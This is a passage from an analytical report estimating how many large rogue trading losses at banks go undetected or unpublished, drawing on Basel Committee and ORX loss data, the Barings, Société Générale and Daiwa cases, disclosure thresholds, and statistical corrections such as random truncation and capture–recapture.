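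The Committee does not name the participants, so the reason for the omission is unknown. Société Générale may have stayed out of the exercise or sent data that ended in December 2007. Allied Irish Banks is also missing, since no Irish banks took part. National Australia Bank's loss, about €208 million at the Committee's exchange rate, could be included, because 11 Australian banks participated. If the bank supplied four years of data, the loss would account for €52 million a year, more than a third of all internal fraud in trading and sales.

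The confidential data therefore omit the largest case in the public record, and most of the cases they do include are missing from that record. As a result, researchers cannot estimate the share of cases that become public by simply dividing the public count by the confidential one. That method works only if the confidential list contains every public case. Otherwise, researchers have to match the two lists case by case, which the anonymization is designed to prevent.

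### Wrong labels and suppressed cells

The ceiling also depends on how banks labelled their losses. In trading and sales, they attributed €732.6 million a year to failures in execution, delivery and process management, five times as much as to internal fraud. A bank that finds a hidden position will usually find unconfirmed trades and unreconciled accounts too, and could record the loss as a process failure. If a tenth of the money in that category came from unauthorized trades, the true figure for internal fraud in trading and sales would be 50 percent higher. Counting every trading and sales loss as unauthorized trading, whatever its label, would put the ceiling at about 21 losses of $100 million a year.

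Outsiders cannot test the labels, because national supervisors replaced each bank's name with a code and deleted comments that might identify it. A comment such as "trader concealed futures positions with false customer trades" would have let outsiders tell rogue trading from theft.

The Basel Committee also suppressed results that came from fewer than four banks. A table of large unauthorized trading losses would probably have been suppressed under this rule, since the public record for those years has only two banks with a case above $100 million. A consortium that published the number of such cases each year would face the same problem, because a count of one for a given region and year could identify the bank.

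The pooled data also leave out cases that nobody discovered, cases that the bank mistook for bad trading, and losses at banks that do not participate. Non-participation probably matters less among the largest trading houses, which have an obvious use for the data, than among mid-sized banks with a small trading desk and weaker controls. Barings, a small merchant bank, would probably not have joined.

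### What banks expected to lose

Sixty-five banks in the exercise also submitted scenarios, which are their own estimates of how often losses of various sizes would occur. The typical bank expected a loss of more than €88 million from any cause once in 100 years, and one of more than €194 million once in 1,000 years. For internal fraud alone, the once-in-1,000-years figure was €58.6 million, slightly less than $100 million.

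Most of the 119 banks supplied three to five years of reliable data, which makes about 500 bank-years in total. The banks reported 41 losses of €100 million or more, which suggests a chance of about 8 percent per bank per year. That is eight times the typical bank's own estimate for a slightly smaller loss.

Much of this gap comes from comparing a median with an average. The Basel Committee uses "typical bank" to mean the median, and the median bank in the exercise had no loss of €10 million or more in its data. It earned 44 percent of its income from retail banking and 8 percent from trading and sales. The 41 large losses were probably concentrated in a minority of large banks, whose estimates may have been much higher. A quarter of the banks with scenarios put their once-in-1,000-years loss above €953 million. Applying the median estimate to a large trading house, or the 8 percent average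 to a savings bank, would produce a large error.

Rogue trading was one of the most common internal-fraud scenarios for trading and sales, with estimated losses between €1 million and €1.2 billion. Banks had until 30 June 2008 to submit their data, five months after Société Générale announced a loss four times as large as the top of that range. Some banks may have drawn up their scenarios before the announcement, and others may have reasonably judged that their trading desks were too small to lose so much. Either way, the scenarios record what banks believed, so researchers cannot use them as independent evidence of how often large losses occur.

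### How long internal fraud stays hidden

The ORX records include the dates when a loss event occurred, when the bank discovered it and when the bank booked the loss. Aldasoro and colleagues found that banks discovered internal frauds an average of 299 days after they occurred and booked the losses 149 days after that, about 15 months in total. For all events, the averages were 251 and 184 days.

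| Event type | Days to discovery | Days from discovery to booking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | 299 | 149 | 448 |
| External fraud | 117 | 81 | 199 |
| Business practices | 566 | 261 | 827 |
| Transactions and process management | 254 | 143 | 397 |
| All events | 251 | 184 | 435 |

Internal fraud takes more than twice as long to discover as external fraud, presumably because insiders know which checks to avoid. Improper business practices, such as selling unsuitable products, take even longer to discover. Their costs often become known through complaints and lawsuits years after the sale.

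The 299-day average underestimates how long internal frauds last, because it includes only frauds that banks have discovered and booked, and the longest-running ones are the most likely to be missing. It also covers all internal fraud, which is mostly small retail cases if the ORX members resemble the banks in the Basel exercise. Large trading losses may take longer to discover than the average internal fraud, because traders who avoid discovery have more time to increase their positions. Iguchi's fraud at Daiwa, for example, lasted 12 years.

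Aldasoro and colleagues also estimated the chance that a bank discovers a still-undiscovered event at a given moment. For banks of the same size and region, the chance was about 40 percent higher for an external fraud than for an internal one. Small banks were slower than large ones to discover losses. The estimate includes only events that were eventually discovered, so it cannot show what share of frauds are never found.

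Because of these delays, the researchers cut off their analysis at the end of 2017, although the ORX records ran to early 2019.

Supervision appears to speed up discovery, although the estimated effect is hard to believe. The study compares regions on an index of regulation and supervision that runs from 0 to 1. In its model, a 0.1 increase in the index makes discovery at any given moment about 2.4 times as likely. The index ranged only from 0.56 to 1 in the data and changed slowly, so the estimate may reflect other differences between regions and periods, such as better computer systems.

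The study also found that operational losses follow credit booms. When lending relative to GDP rose one standard deviation above its trend, losses as a share of income were 8 percent higher a year later, mainly because losses were more frequent. If unauthorized trading follows the same pattern, credit booms are another reason for cases to cluster. But an 8 percent effect is far too small to explain why all eight public cases date from before 2012.

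### Supervisors' records and public loss tables

American regulators hold detailed loss records for US banks. Supervisors can require banks to report, so these records should have fewer gaps than a voluntary pool, at least for the banks they cover. Researchers have published statistical results from US data without releasing the individual losses. Aldasoro and colleagues cite work by Abdymomunov and colleagues, who found that operational losses at US banks rise during recessions, and by Curti and colleagues, who found that larger institutions have larger losses. Neither result separates rogue trading from other causes. A supervisor with access to the records could count the large cases and, knowing which bank reported each loss, compare them with the public list.

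The final Basel III rules require larger banks to publish their annual operational loss totals, which can rule out some unauthorized trading losses. A bank with total operational losses of €40 million in a year cannot have booked an unauthorized trading loss of $100 million that year, unless it recovered much of the money. A researcher could go through the tables bank by bank to find all the years in which a large case was impossible.

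This would work best for smaller banks. In 2007, banks in the Basel exercise that used their own models to set operational risk capital, generally the larger ones, lost an average of €146 million each, compared with €25 million for the others. ORX members reported losses of €13.8 billion for 2024, or about €170 million per bank if around 80 took part. A hidden trading loss of $100 million would go unnoticed in a total of that size, so the tables reveal least about the banks with the largest trading desks. The tables also cover only ten years. Those for 2025 begin in 2016, after all eight cases in the narrow count had become public, so they can help test whether the quiet period since then is real but cannot show what the earlier lists missed.

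## Cases nearly missed, and losses the bank knew of but did not publish

Several of the known cases nearly went unrecorded, so their histories help explain how a loss could stay off the public lists, which a bank's annual loss total cannot do. Nick Leeson at Barings and Jérôme Kerviel at Société Générale each reached a point where he could have stopped without leaving a loss. Toshihide Iguchi's losses at Daiwa came to light because he confessed. By then, Daiwa's managers had hidden an earlier trading loss at an American subsidiary for years.

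### Leeson's recovered account

Leeson ran both the trading and the paperwork at Barings' futures subsidiary in Singapore. On 3 July 1992, two days after the subsidiary began trading on the local futures exchange, he opened account 88888, officially for small trading errors. Within a week, he ordered a software change so that the account no longer appeared in reports of market activity, according to *Doubling*, a study of his trading by Brown and Steenbeek. By the end of September, the account had lost S$8.8 million, about US$5.5 million, according to Kong's *Collapse of Barings*.

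In 1993, the loss Leeson had hidden in account 88888 reached £6 million. Japanese share prices then rose, and the account moved into profit in July. In *How account 88888 sank Britain's oldest bank*, a set of newspaper extracts from his memoir, Leeson recalls his relief that night. He used the account again first thing on Monday morning.

A convicted trader's memoir is weak evidence on its own, and this story makes Leeson look bold. But Brown and Steenbeek, who also drew on the official British and Singaporean reports, write that he always recovered his losses until October 1993. The two accounts roughly agree on the hidden loss at the end of that year, which Leeson puts at £23 million and Brown and Steenbeek put at about $36 million. If he had closed the account for good in July, Barings would have had false entries in its books but no loss.

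The account also showed a balance of zero at the end of 1993, this time because Leeson had sold options on the Japanese share index for an amount equal to the losses he had already realized. The options carried an unrealized loss of about ¥4 billion, which an auditor who looked only at the balance would have missed.

By the end of 1994, Leeson's hidden loss at Barings had passed £200 million, while the draft accounts showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million. Barings had about £350 million of capital, so discovery might not have destroyed it, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). In early February 1995, Leeson briefly won back his losses since the new year, though not the earlier £200 million, but three weeks later the loss had reached £827 million.

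### Kerviel's hidden profit

Société Générale's internal inspection report, *Mission Green* (2008), traces Kerviel's concealed positions back to 2005. They stayed below €135 million until the end of 2006. In 2007, he bet that European share indices would fall. One position reached €28 billion in June and another €30 billion in October, and he closed the second in November. By 31 December, he had made about €1.5 billion that he could not explain and that did not appear in the bank's results.

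He then bet €49 billion in January 2008 that the indices would rise. The bank lost €6.4 billion closing this position. It published a loss of €4.9 billion after subtracting the hidden profit from 2007.

To hide the profit, Kerviel recorded imaginary trades that lost money. On 1 March 2007, for example, he entered a purchase of 2,266,500 SolarWorld shares at €63 and a sale of the same number at €53. The pair left his position unchanged and created a false loss of €22.7 million. The inspectors found 115 transactions of this kind.

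The evidence for the hidden profit is strong. On 31 December, Kerviel's trading assistant sent him an email whose subject line gave a valuation of €1,464,129,513. The inspectors later independently reconstructed the figure as €1,487 million.

Walking away would have been harder for Kerviel than for Leeson, because the profit had left traces. The unit that handled most of his trades had €1.3 billion more cash than usual around the end of December. He had also been passing off some of the hidden profit as ordinary earnings. He declared €25 million from trading on the bank's own account in 2007, but the inspectors could attribute only about €3 million to the strategy he claimed to be using. At that rate, about €22 million a year, he would have needed almost 70 years to declare all of the hidden profit.

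If the bank had discovered him on New Year's Eve, it would have found the same kinds of false trades as it did three weeks later, along with a €1.5 billion gain it did not know it had. The case might well have become a public scandal without being a loss.

### Why a trader who stops leaves no case

The date of discovery decides whether a case enters the count:

| Trader | If discovered | Hidden result | On a list of losses above $100m? |
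|---|---|---|---|
| Leeson | July 1993 | Small profit | No |
| Leeson | End of 1993 | Loss of £23m | No |
| Leeson | End of 1994 | Loss above £200m | Yes, if published |
| Leeson | February 1995 (actual) | Loss of £827m | Yes |
| Kerviel | End of 2007 | Profit of €1.5bn | No |
| Kerviel | January 2008 (actual) | Loss of €4.9bn | Yes |

Leeson's account existed for almost 32 months. For at least the first 18, its discovery would not have produced a case above $100 million.

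How many rogue traders escape the lists by recovering depends on how often they recover and on whether they then stop. Suppose a trader with a hidden losing position recovers with probability *r* and otherwise ends with a large loss. After each recovery, the trader stops for good with probability *s* or else starts again. The chance that the trader never causes a large loss is

*rs* / (1 − *r*(1 − *s*)).

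If nine in ten hidden positions recover and one in ten traders stops after each recovery, 47 percent of rogue traders never cause a large loss. The figure is 82 percent if half stop after each recovery, and zero if none do, because every trader then continues until a position fails.

We cannot estimate from the known cases how many rogue traders recover their losses and stop. Leeson started again within days and Kerviel within weeks, but both are on the list because they started again. A trader who recovered and stopped in 1993 would look honest today. Leaving such traders out does not distort the base rate of large losses, because they caused none.

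Such traders may even look talented. Brown and Steenbeek argue that Leeson kept doubling his losing bets. A trader who does this shows high and steady returns until he fails. In 1994, the Barings group that included Leeson's desk reported five times its planned profit, and nobody at the bank questioned it.

Managers may also notice a breach and let it go. In July 2005, Kerviel's manager found him holding about €10 million of shares in the insurer Allianz overnight without a hedge. Société Générale says he was reprimanded informally. Investigators documented the episode three years later, after a loss several hundred times the size of that position. Without a later scandal, such an episode would probably go unrecorded.

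How much Kerviel's superiors knew is disputed. The bank's inspectors concluded that his superiors did not know about the false trades or the size of his positions. Mediapart, a French news site, quotes an expert report that found it "barely plausible" that his direct superior did not know, given the number of alerts in 2007. According to the same report, the bank had to pay €2 billion in margin calls, the cash that a clearing house demands to cover losses on open positions, on 19 October 2007 alone. If the expert is right, the trades were closer to being tolerated than to going undetected, and everyone who knew of them might have been content if they had ended in profit.

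### Iguchi's confession

Daiwa learned of Iguchi's losses from Iguchi himself, in a letter to the bank's president that Time's *A Blown Billion* dates to 13 July 1995. In its charges against Daiwa, the Federal Reserve (1995) wrote that he had confessed to secretly losing about $1.1 billion on US government bonds over 11 years.

Iguchi traded the bonds and also ran the department that held securities for the New York branch and its customers. When he lost money, he sold some of those securities to cover the loss and falsified the records. Bankers Trust kept the securities on Daiwa's behalf, and its monthly statements reached Iguchi first. The Independent, citing the FBI, reported that he replaced them with forgeries on Bankers Trust stationery. One of the forged statements showed $4.6 billion. After the confession, Daiwa asked Bankers Trust for the balance directly, which could have exposed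 him years earlier, and found that the statement was false.

Bank examiners had come close to discovering the losses. They criticized the branch's poor controls in November 1992 and again in November 1993. Iguchi and other officials led them to believe that he no longer controlled both trading and custody, but the Federal Reserve had reason to think that he had never stopped.

Daiwa is one of only four bank cases above $1 billion in the narrow count, and without Iguchi's confession the count at that time would have been one lower. The shortfall might have come out later anyway, since customers could ask for their securities back. But a loss of this size went undetected through years of audits and examinations, so the fact that a bank has found no large loss is weak evidence that it has none.

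### Eight weeks of silence

Daiwa said that its senior managers learned of the losses on 24 July. They told Japan's Ministry of Finance on 8 August and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on 18 September, which was 56 days after 24 July and 67 days after the date of the letter. According to *Daiwa Bank and the Supervision of Foreign Banks* (Helfer 1995), by Ricki Helfer, who chaired the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the managers in the meantime directed the branch to conceal the losses and to continue transactions that would keep them hidden.

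The US Attorney said that the branch's general manager, Masahiro Tsuda, had told Iguchi to erase the computer disk that held his confession, The Independent reported. Prosecutors alleged in the indictment that Daiwa's officials feared severe repercussions if the American authorities learned of the loss, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995).

The delay did not change the annual count, because the confession and the announcement both fell in 1995. But it shows that the managers of a large bank were willing to hide a billion-dollar loss from one of their supervisors, at least for a time. The Japanese ministry knew of the loss for almost six weeks and did not tell its American counterparts.

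### The earlier loss at Daiwa's subsidiary

On 5 October 1995, with government investigations under way, Daiwa disclosed that its New York subsidiary, Daiwa Bank Trust Company, had also lost about $97 million net on trading between about 1984 and 1987. At least some of the trades were unauthorized. Helfer testified that senior managers at both companies had helped to falsify records and had shifted the losses to entities in the Cayman Islands, and that the parent had absorbed the losses.

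Routine supervision did not reveal this well-documented absorbed loss. Federal and state examiners inspected the subsidiary ten times between October 1984 and January 1994, and criticized its policies and controls every time. At several examinations, they objected that the bank did not enforce its holiday rule. Examiners encourage banks to send every employee away for two uninterrupted weeks a year, because a culprit usually has to be present to keep altering the records. Outside accountants also audited the subsidiary annually, and Helfer had seen no sign that they noticed the losses.

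Helfer explained that bank examinations are generally not designed to find fraud by people determined to evade them. Examiners rely on the bank's own records and on what its officials tell them, and they look harder only when they see a warning sign. In this case, senior managers were falsifying the records and misleading the examiners.

The loss was $3 million below the $100 million threshold, so the narrow count would exclude it even if all the trades were unauthorized. In 2025 dollars, it is about $275 million. Daiwa disclosed it eight years after the trading ended, and only after Iguchi's much larger loss had drawn investigators. A bank that absorbed a similar loss in the 1980s and had no later scandal would have had little reason to disclose it.

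However, Daiwa may be a poor guide to other banks. Managers who falsify accounts to hide one loss probably also tolerate the weak controls that allow the next one. Banks with a later scandal would then be more likely than others to have hidden an earlier loss, so an estimate based on them would overstate how often banks absorb losses in secret.

Goldman Sachs lost $118 million on Matthew Taylor's trades in 2007, and the loss became widely known in 2012. The bank did not necessarily conceal it, but anyone who compiled a list of cases in 2010 would probably have missed it.

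### Whom a bank has to tell

Investors and supervisors receive different information. A bank with listed shares must tell investors about a material loss, meaning one important enough to affect a reasonable investor's judgement. It can usually include a smaller loss in its trading results without explaining the cause.

Banks report more to supervisors than they publish. At the time of the Daiwa case, a foreign bank operating in the United States had 30 days to report suspected crime to the Federal Reserve and law enforcement. Counting from 24 July, Daiwa's deadline was 23 August. The law also required its subsidiary to report trading losses and any unauthorized trading to the FDIC and the New York State Banking Department. American banks now report suspected crimes in suspicious activity reports, which the law forbids them to publish.

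The 30-day duty depended on suspicion of a crime, so it could apply even when a bank had lost nothing. Leeson's account, for example, had recovered its losses by July 1993. An American branch that found an account in that state would have had false records to report, but no loss. Supervisors' files may therefore contain cases that are missing from both the public lists and the banks' loss databases.

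The penalty for hiding a loss from supervisors can be worse than the loss. On 1 November 1995, American authorities ordered Daiwa to end all its banking operations in the United States. Other banks presumably took note, and a bank that finds a large hidden loss today has good reason to tell its supervisor quickly. But confidential reports don't add cases to the public list, so greater openness towards supervisors could leave the share of cases that become public unchanged.

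### How large a loss a bank can absorb quietly

Auditors often take 5 percent of annual pre-tax profit as a starting point for deciding what is material. By that rule, a bank must earn more than

$100 million ÷ 0.05 = $2 billion

a year before a loss of $100 million becomes small enough to pass without comment. For a loss of $1 billion, it must earn more than $20 billion, which only a few of the world's largest banks do. The limits are tighter for banks that publish quarterly results, if investors compare the loss with a single quarter's profit.

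| Annual pre-tax profit | 5% of a year's profit | 5% of an average quarter's profit |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5bn | $25m | $6m |
| $2bn | $100m | $25m |
| $8bn | $400m | $100m |
| $20bn | $1bn | $250m |
| $80bn | $4bn | $1bn |

Barings reported a pre-tax profit of about £100 million for 1993, so it could have absorbed a loss of only about £5 million, or 5% of that profit, without publishing it. Leeson was already hiding £23 million. A medium-sized loss is therefore harder to keep quiet at a small bank than at a large one, even though it may be too small for a list that starts at $100 million.

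A loss of $100 million would have been a much smaller share of profit at Société Générale. International Business Times' *SocGen controls lacked depth* reports that after the Kerviel loss, the bank expected its 2007 net profit to fall by 82 percent to €947 million, which implies a profit of about €5.3 billion in 2006. A $100 million loss, then around €75 million, would have been about 1.4 percent of that 2006 profit, compared with 93 percent for Kerviel's loss. Goldman's $118 million loss would have been below the 5 percent threshold at any bank earning more than $2.4 billion before tax, and Goldman earned several times that in 2007.

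The 5 percent rule is only a rough guide to which losses go unpublished. A small loss can become public if the bank calls the police, the trader sues over a dismissal, or a supervisor publishes an order. A fraud may also matter to investors when an honest mistake of the same size would not, especially if a senior manager took part.

A large loss can also stay partly hidden. The bank may publish the amount but blame the market, so investors know that it lost money but not that an employee broke the rules. Or it may offset the loss with gains elsewhere. In the autumn of 1995, Daiwa sold $336 million of property to help cover Iguchi's losses, according to Time. Even if the whole sale price had been profit, the sale would have covered less than a third of the $1.1 billion he lost.

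These sums support the expectation that the hidden share is larger at $100 million than at $1 billion, but they apply only to losses the bank has found. Iguchi's loss was far above any plausible limit for Daiwa, but it stayed out of the accounts because the bank did not know about it.

The cases also make it very unlikely that the hidden share is zero. A researcher using the public lists at the end of 1994 would have found no bank loss above $100 million since 1980, although Leeson was then hiding losses of more than £200 million in Singapore and Iguchi had been hiding losses in New York for ten years. Today's list is complete only if no bank trader is now hiding a similar loss and no bank has absorbed one without publishing it.

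A handful of cases is too few to estimate what share of losses stays hidden. The loss at Daiwa's subsidiary became public because a bigger scandal at the parent exposed it. One known example suggests about two absorbed losses in total if half of them eventually come out by a similar accident, but about 20 if only one in 20 does.

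## Statistical corrections for losses not published or not yet found

Researchers can try to estimate the number of missing cases from patterns in the recorded ones. Random truncation uses the sizes of published losses, capture–recapture uses the overlap between two lists, and a delay correction uses how long known frauds went undetected.

### Databases built from news reports

Several companies sell databases of operational losses found in public sources. *Using Loss Data to Quantify Operational Risk* (De Fontnouvelle, DeJesus-Rueff and colleagues, 2003) used two of them to estimate how many losses never become public. The vendors, OpRisk Analytics and OpVantage, searched news reports, court filings and company filings for losses above $1 million. The researchers, who worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, published a later version as *Capital and Risk* (2006).

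In both databases, the median US loss is $6 million and a quarter of US losses exceed $17 million. Trading and sales accounts for 9 percent of the US losses in each, but has the largest extreme losses of any business line. The databases differ more on internal fraud, where one loss in 20 exceeds $42 million in one and $110 million in the other. The researchers suspect that the vendors classified events differently, since both draw on similar news sources.

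A loss can be missing from such a database because the bank judged it immaterial or settled it confidentially, journalists ignored it, or the vendor overlooked the article about it. The researchers also dropped losses that were only roughly estimated. They restricted the analysis to losses in the United States and converted all amounts to 2002 dollars.

### The random truncation model

The random truncation model gives each loss an unobserved cut-off that it must exceed to enter the database. The cut-off depends on the location, the business line, any legal proceedings and the habits of the executives and reporters involved. Let *x* be the natural logarithm of the loss in millions of dollars, so that *x* is 0 at $1 million and about 4.6 at $100 million. If *f*(*x*) is the density of all losses and *G*(*x*) is the chance that a loss of size *x* exceeds its cut-off, the density of the losses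 in the database is

*f*(*x*)*G*(*x*) / ∫*f*(*t*)*G*(*t*)d*t*.

The integral is the share of all losses above $1 million that enter the database. Dividing by it makes the density add up to one.

Only the product of *f* and *G* is visible in the data, so the researchers had to assume a shape for each. They took *f* to be exponential:

*f*(*x*) = exp(−*x*/*b*)/*b*.

Extreme value theory, the mathematics of rare large events, suggests this shape for the logarithms of losses above a high threshold. In dollars, it means that the chance of a loss exceeding *X* million is *X* to the power −1/*b*. A larger *b* makes very large losses more common. For *G*, they first tried a normal distribution of cut-offs, but the calculations often failed to converge. They chose the similar logistic curve instead:

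*G*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*x* − τ)/β)).

Here τ (tau) is the logarithm of the loss that has a 50 percent chance of entering the database, and β (beta) sets how gradually the chance rises with loss size. The estimates are *b* = 0.64, β = 0.78 and τ = 4.45 for OpRisk Analytics, and *b* = 0.66, β = 0.82 and τ = 4.46 for OpVantage. Both values of τ correspond to a loss of about $86 million.

The 2003 paper prints the formula for *G* with β multiplying the bracket, whereas the version above divides the bracket by β. The printed version gives the probabilities that the paper quotes, 80 percent at $500 million and 10 percent at $5 million, but it doesn't fit the data. With the OpRisk estimates, it predicts that one recorded loss in 100 exceeds about $88 million, but the actual figure is $302 million. Dividing by β predicts about $290 million and also comes close at the lower percentiles, so the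 researchers almost certainly fitted that version.

| Size of loss | OpRisk Analytics | OpVantage | OpRisk, formula as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 6% | 7% | 16% |
| $100 million | 55% | 54% | 53% |
| $1 billion | 96% | 95% | 87% |

The choice of formula hardly matters for a bank loss of $100 million, because that is close to the size at which the curve crosses 50 percent. Under either formula, such a loss has only slightly better than even odds of entering the database.

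Statistical error makes that figure much less precise than the agreement between the databases suggests. The standard error of τ for OpRisk is 0.36, so the loss with even odds could plausibly be from $42 million to $173 million. Holding β fixed, the chance then ranges from 33 to 75 percent for a $100 million loss, but only from 90 to 98 percent for a $1 billion loss.

### Lower severity, higher frequency

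Correcting for unpublished losses lowers the estimated size of the typical loss and raises the estimated number of losses. Suppose banks suffer 1,000 losses of $10 million and ten of $1 billion. If each smaller loss has a 6 percent chance of becoming public and each larger one has a 96 percent chance, about 60 of the smaller losses and nearly all ten of the larger ones become public. About one in seven public losses is then a billion-dollar loss, compared with about one in 100 of all losses. Dividing each public count by its disclosure probability restores the original numbers, adding about 940 small losses and almost no large ones.

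In the fitted model, about one in 80 losses above $1 million enters the OpRisk database. The correction lowers the 99th percentile of losses from $302 million to $19 million.

The lower severity reduces the capital a bank needs, because the bank already knows from its own records how often it has losses above $1 million. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues say a typical large international bank has 50 to 80 such losses a year. A bank with 60 a year would expect a loss above $302 million about every 20 months if it took loss sizes straight from the OpRisk database, but only about every 125 years if it used the corrected sizes.

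However, the capital estimate is very sensitive to *b*. For a bank with 60 losses a year, the researchers simulated the total annual loss that it would exceed only once in 1,000 years. The result was $600 million with *b* at 0.55 and $4.0 billion with *b* at 0.75. Both values of *b* are within about one and a half standard errors of the estimated *b*.

If an analyst has only a public list of cases and no independent count of losses, correcting for unpublished losses raises the estimated frequency. One way to do this is to count each case as one divided by its probability of becoming public. A published loss that had a 50 percent chance of becoming public then counts as two losses, itself and one that was not published.

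With the OpRisk estimates and no adjustment for inflation, this correction raises the narrow count from eight bank cases to 9.0, adding one hidden case above $100 million in 31 years. Almost all of the increase comes from Goldman Sachs and National Australia Bank. Goldman Sachs's $118 million loss counts as 1.7 cases, while the other seven losses were so large that each counts as between 1.0 and 1.2.

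### Whether trading losses are easier to hide

The answer changes if trading losses have their own disclosure curve. The researchers fitted versions of the model in which different parameters vary by business line. In one version, losses in every line have the same size distribution but different chances of becoming public. A trading loss then has an even chance of becoming public only at about $190 million to $200 million. In another version, the size distribution varies by business line, but the chances of publication don't.

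| Assumption | Chance for a $100m trading loss | Chance for a $1bn trading loss |
|---|---|---|
| Same sizes, different disclosure | 27% to 29% | 91% |
| Different sizes, same disclosure | 58% to 59% | 97% |

Large losses may be common among published trading losses either because trading produces them more often or because smaller trading losses are easier to keep quiet. The statistical tests could not reject either explanation, so the database alone cannot settle which is right. If trading losses are easier to hide, the corrected count rises from the eight public cases to about 11, with the Goldman Sachs case alone counted as 3.1.

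This estimate is fragile because it depends so heavily on one case. If Goldman's loss had stayed secret, the correction would have raised the total only from seven cases to just under eight, even though Goldman's was missing.

### Limits of the truncation model

The fitted size distribution covers all operational losses, and rogue trading losses don't appear to follow it. With *b* at 0.64, there should be about 36 losses above $100 million for every loss above $1 billion. The four public rogue trading losses above $1 billion would then imply about 150 above $100 million since 1995, of which more than 100 should have become public, but the public record has eight.

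One explanation is that rogue traders raise their stakes after losing, so their losses are more likely than other operational losses to grow from $100 million to $1 billion. Another is that many more medium-sized rogue trading losses stayed hidden than the model allows for, but this is less convincing because 150 cases in 31 years is almost five a year, about twice the ceiling of 2.3 that the Basel Committee's 2008 exercise implied for its 119 banks. The first explanation makes it safer to borrow the model's disclosure probabilities than its distribution of sizes, although those probabilities are also based on all kinds of loss, not only rogue trading.

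The model also assumes that the cut-off is statistically independent of loss size. The largest losses tend to happen at the largest banks, which can absorb more without publishing the cause. If cut-offs are higher where losses are larger, the model will overstate how many large losses become public. The researchers found no significant relationship between a bank's size and *b*. This is somewhat reassuring about loss sizes, but it doesn't test the cut-offs directly.

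A more basic limit is that the model cannot correct for losses that are missing at the same rate at every size. Suppose banks detect only half of their losses, whatever the size. The chance that a loss enters the database falls from *G*(*x*) to 0.5*G*(*x*), but the 0.5 cancels out because it appears in both the numerator and the integral. The database would contain half as many losses with the same distribution of sizes, so the estimates of *b*, β and τ would not change. Because the logistic curve approaches 100 percent for very large losses, the model can measure only how much less often smaller losses become public.

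*Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques* (de Fontnouvelle, Jordan and Rosengren, 2005) analysed confidential internal records from six large international banks and found results consistent with studies of public losses. This supports the correction for unpublished losses but doesn't help with undetected ones, which are missing from the banks' records too.

### Overlap between two lists

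Capture–recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Biologists developed it to count animals, by marking those they caught and seeing how many of the next catch were already marked. Suppose one researcher lists 60 rogue trading cases, another lists 50, and 40 cases appear on both lists. The researcher with 60 cases found 40 of the other's 50, or 80 percent. If that researcher also found 80 percent of all cases, the total is 60 ÷ 0.8 = 75. In general, for lists of *n*₁ and *n*₂ cases with *m* in common, the estimate is

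*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

Together, the two lists contain 70 different cases (60 + 50 − 40), so the method gives an estimate of five cases missing from both.

The method assumes that appearing on one list makes a case neither more nor less likely to appear on the other, which is false if both researchers read the same newspapers. Suppose 200 cases occurred, newspapers reported 75 of them, and both researchers worked only from newspapers. One found 60 of the reported cases and the other found 50. If they searched independently, about 40 cases would appear on both lists, and the formula would give an estimate of about 75. That is the number of cases in the newspapers, so the estimate would omit the 125 that were never reported there.

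The published lists of rogue traders share sources. The register in *Whale Watching on the Trading Floor* draws on three earlier works and includes seven of the eight cases in the narrow count. Treating the register and the narrow count as independent lists gives an estimated total of 8 × 7 ÷ 7 = 8 cases, which implies that none are hidden. The formula gives this result whenever one list contains all of the other, however many cases are missing from both.

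Researchers who count killings have studied this problem in detail. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics compared two official lists of killings by police, covering 2003 to 2009 and 2011, and estimated a total of 7,427. Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, argued that this was too low. In 26 states, one of the lists relied entirely on the media, and a killing prominent enough to get media coverage was probably also more likely to appear on the other list.

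They measured the dependence with an odds ratio, which compares the odds of appearing on one list for cases that are on the other list with the odds for cases that are not. Independent lists have a ratio of 1. For any ratio θ (theta), the number of cases missing from both lists is

θ × (cases only on one list × cases only on the other) ÷ cases on both.

The two lists share 1,681 killings, while 1,939 appear only on one and 1,704 only on the other. If the lists were independent, 1,966 killings would be missing from both. Two lists are not enough to estimate θ, so Lum and Ball estimated it from homicide data in Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria, where they had at least three lists each. Most pairs of lists there overlapped more than independent lists would. If the American lists are similarly dependent, the total rises to about 10,000, which corresponds to a θ of about 2.4.

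The same ratio would raise the number of missing cases in the rogue trading example from 5 to 12, and the total from 75 to 82. A ratio of 10 would raise the total to 120. Nobody has measured θ for lists of trading losses, and the value for police killings may be a poor guide to it.

A supervisor would have a better pair of lists if it compared newspaper reports with its own confidential files. The two would still be dependent, because public penalties lead to news coverage and news coverage prompts supervisors to open files. The overlap would again be too large and the estimate too low. If banks confess to supervisors partly to avoid publicity, that would bias the estimate upward.

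Errors in the records can also hide matches between the lists. *Capture–Recapture, Epidemiology, and List Mismatches* (Seber, Huakau and Simmons, 2000) examines this problem using diabetes patients as an example, and treats a missed match like a tag that has fallen off an animal. If researchers overlooked ten of the 40 shared cases, the estimated total would rise from 75 to 100. This is a serious risk with anonymized bank records, because a newspaper might give a loss before subtracting recoveries and date it by its announcement, while the bank's record gives a different amount and the date of the first false trade.

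Even if cases were matched perfectly between lists, estimates for losses above $100 million would be imprecise because there are so few such losses. If one list had eight cases and another had seven, five shared cases would imply a total of about 11, while four would imply 14.

### Cases still under way

A fraud that began last year may not come to light for several years. If new cases begin at a steady rate and every case is eventually found, the average number under way at any moment is the rate multiplied by the average time to detection. The narrow count gives 0.13 cases above $1 billion a year. *Whale Watching on the Trading Floor* puts the time to detection for a typical rogue trader at more than two and a half years, which gives

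0.13 × 2.5 ≈ 0.3

cases under way. With cases starting independently, there is about a 28 percent chance that at least one is under way now.

The average is longer for the largest bank losses, at five years. The same source gives 2.5 years each for Barings and Société Générale, about three for UBS and 12 for Daiwa. GlobalCapital puts Daiwa at 11 years, which barely changes the average.

| Average concealment | Basis | Under way, above $1bn | Under way, above $100m |
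|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 years | All internal fraud in ORX data | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2.5 years | Typical rogue trader | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 5 years | Mean of the four largest bank cases | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 12 years | Daiwa | 1.6 | 3.1 |

Daiwa accounts for 12 of the 20 years of concealment in the four largest cases. Long-running frauds are a minority of all cases but a larger share of those still hidden at any given time, so averages based on known cases are probably too low.

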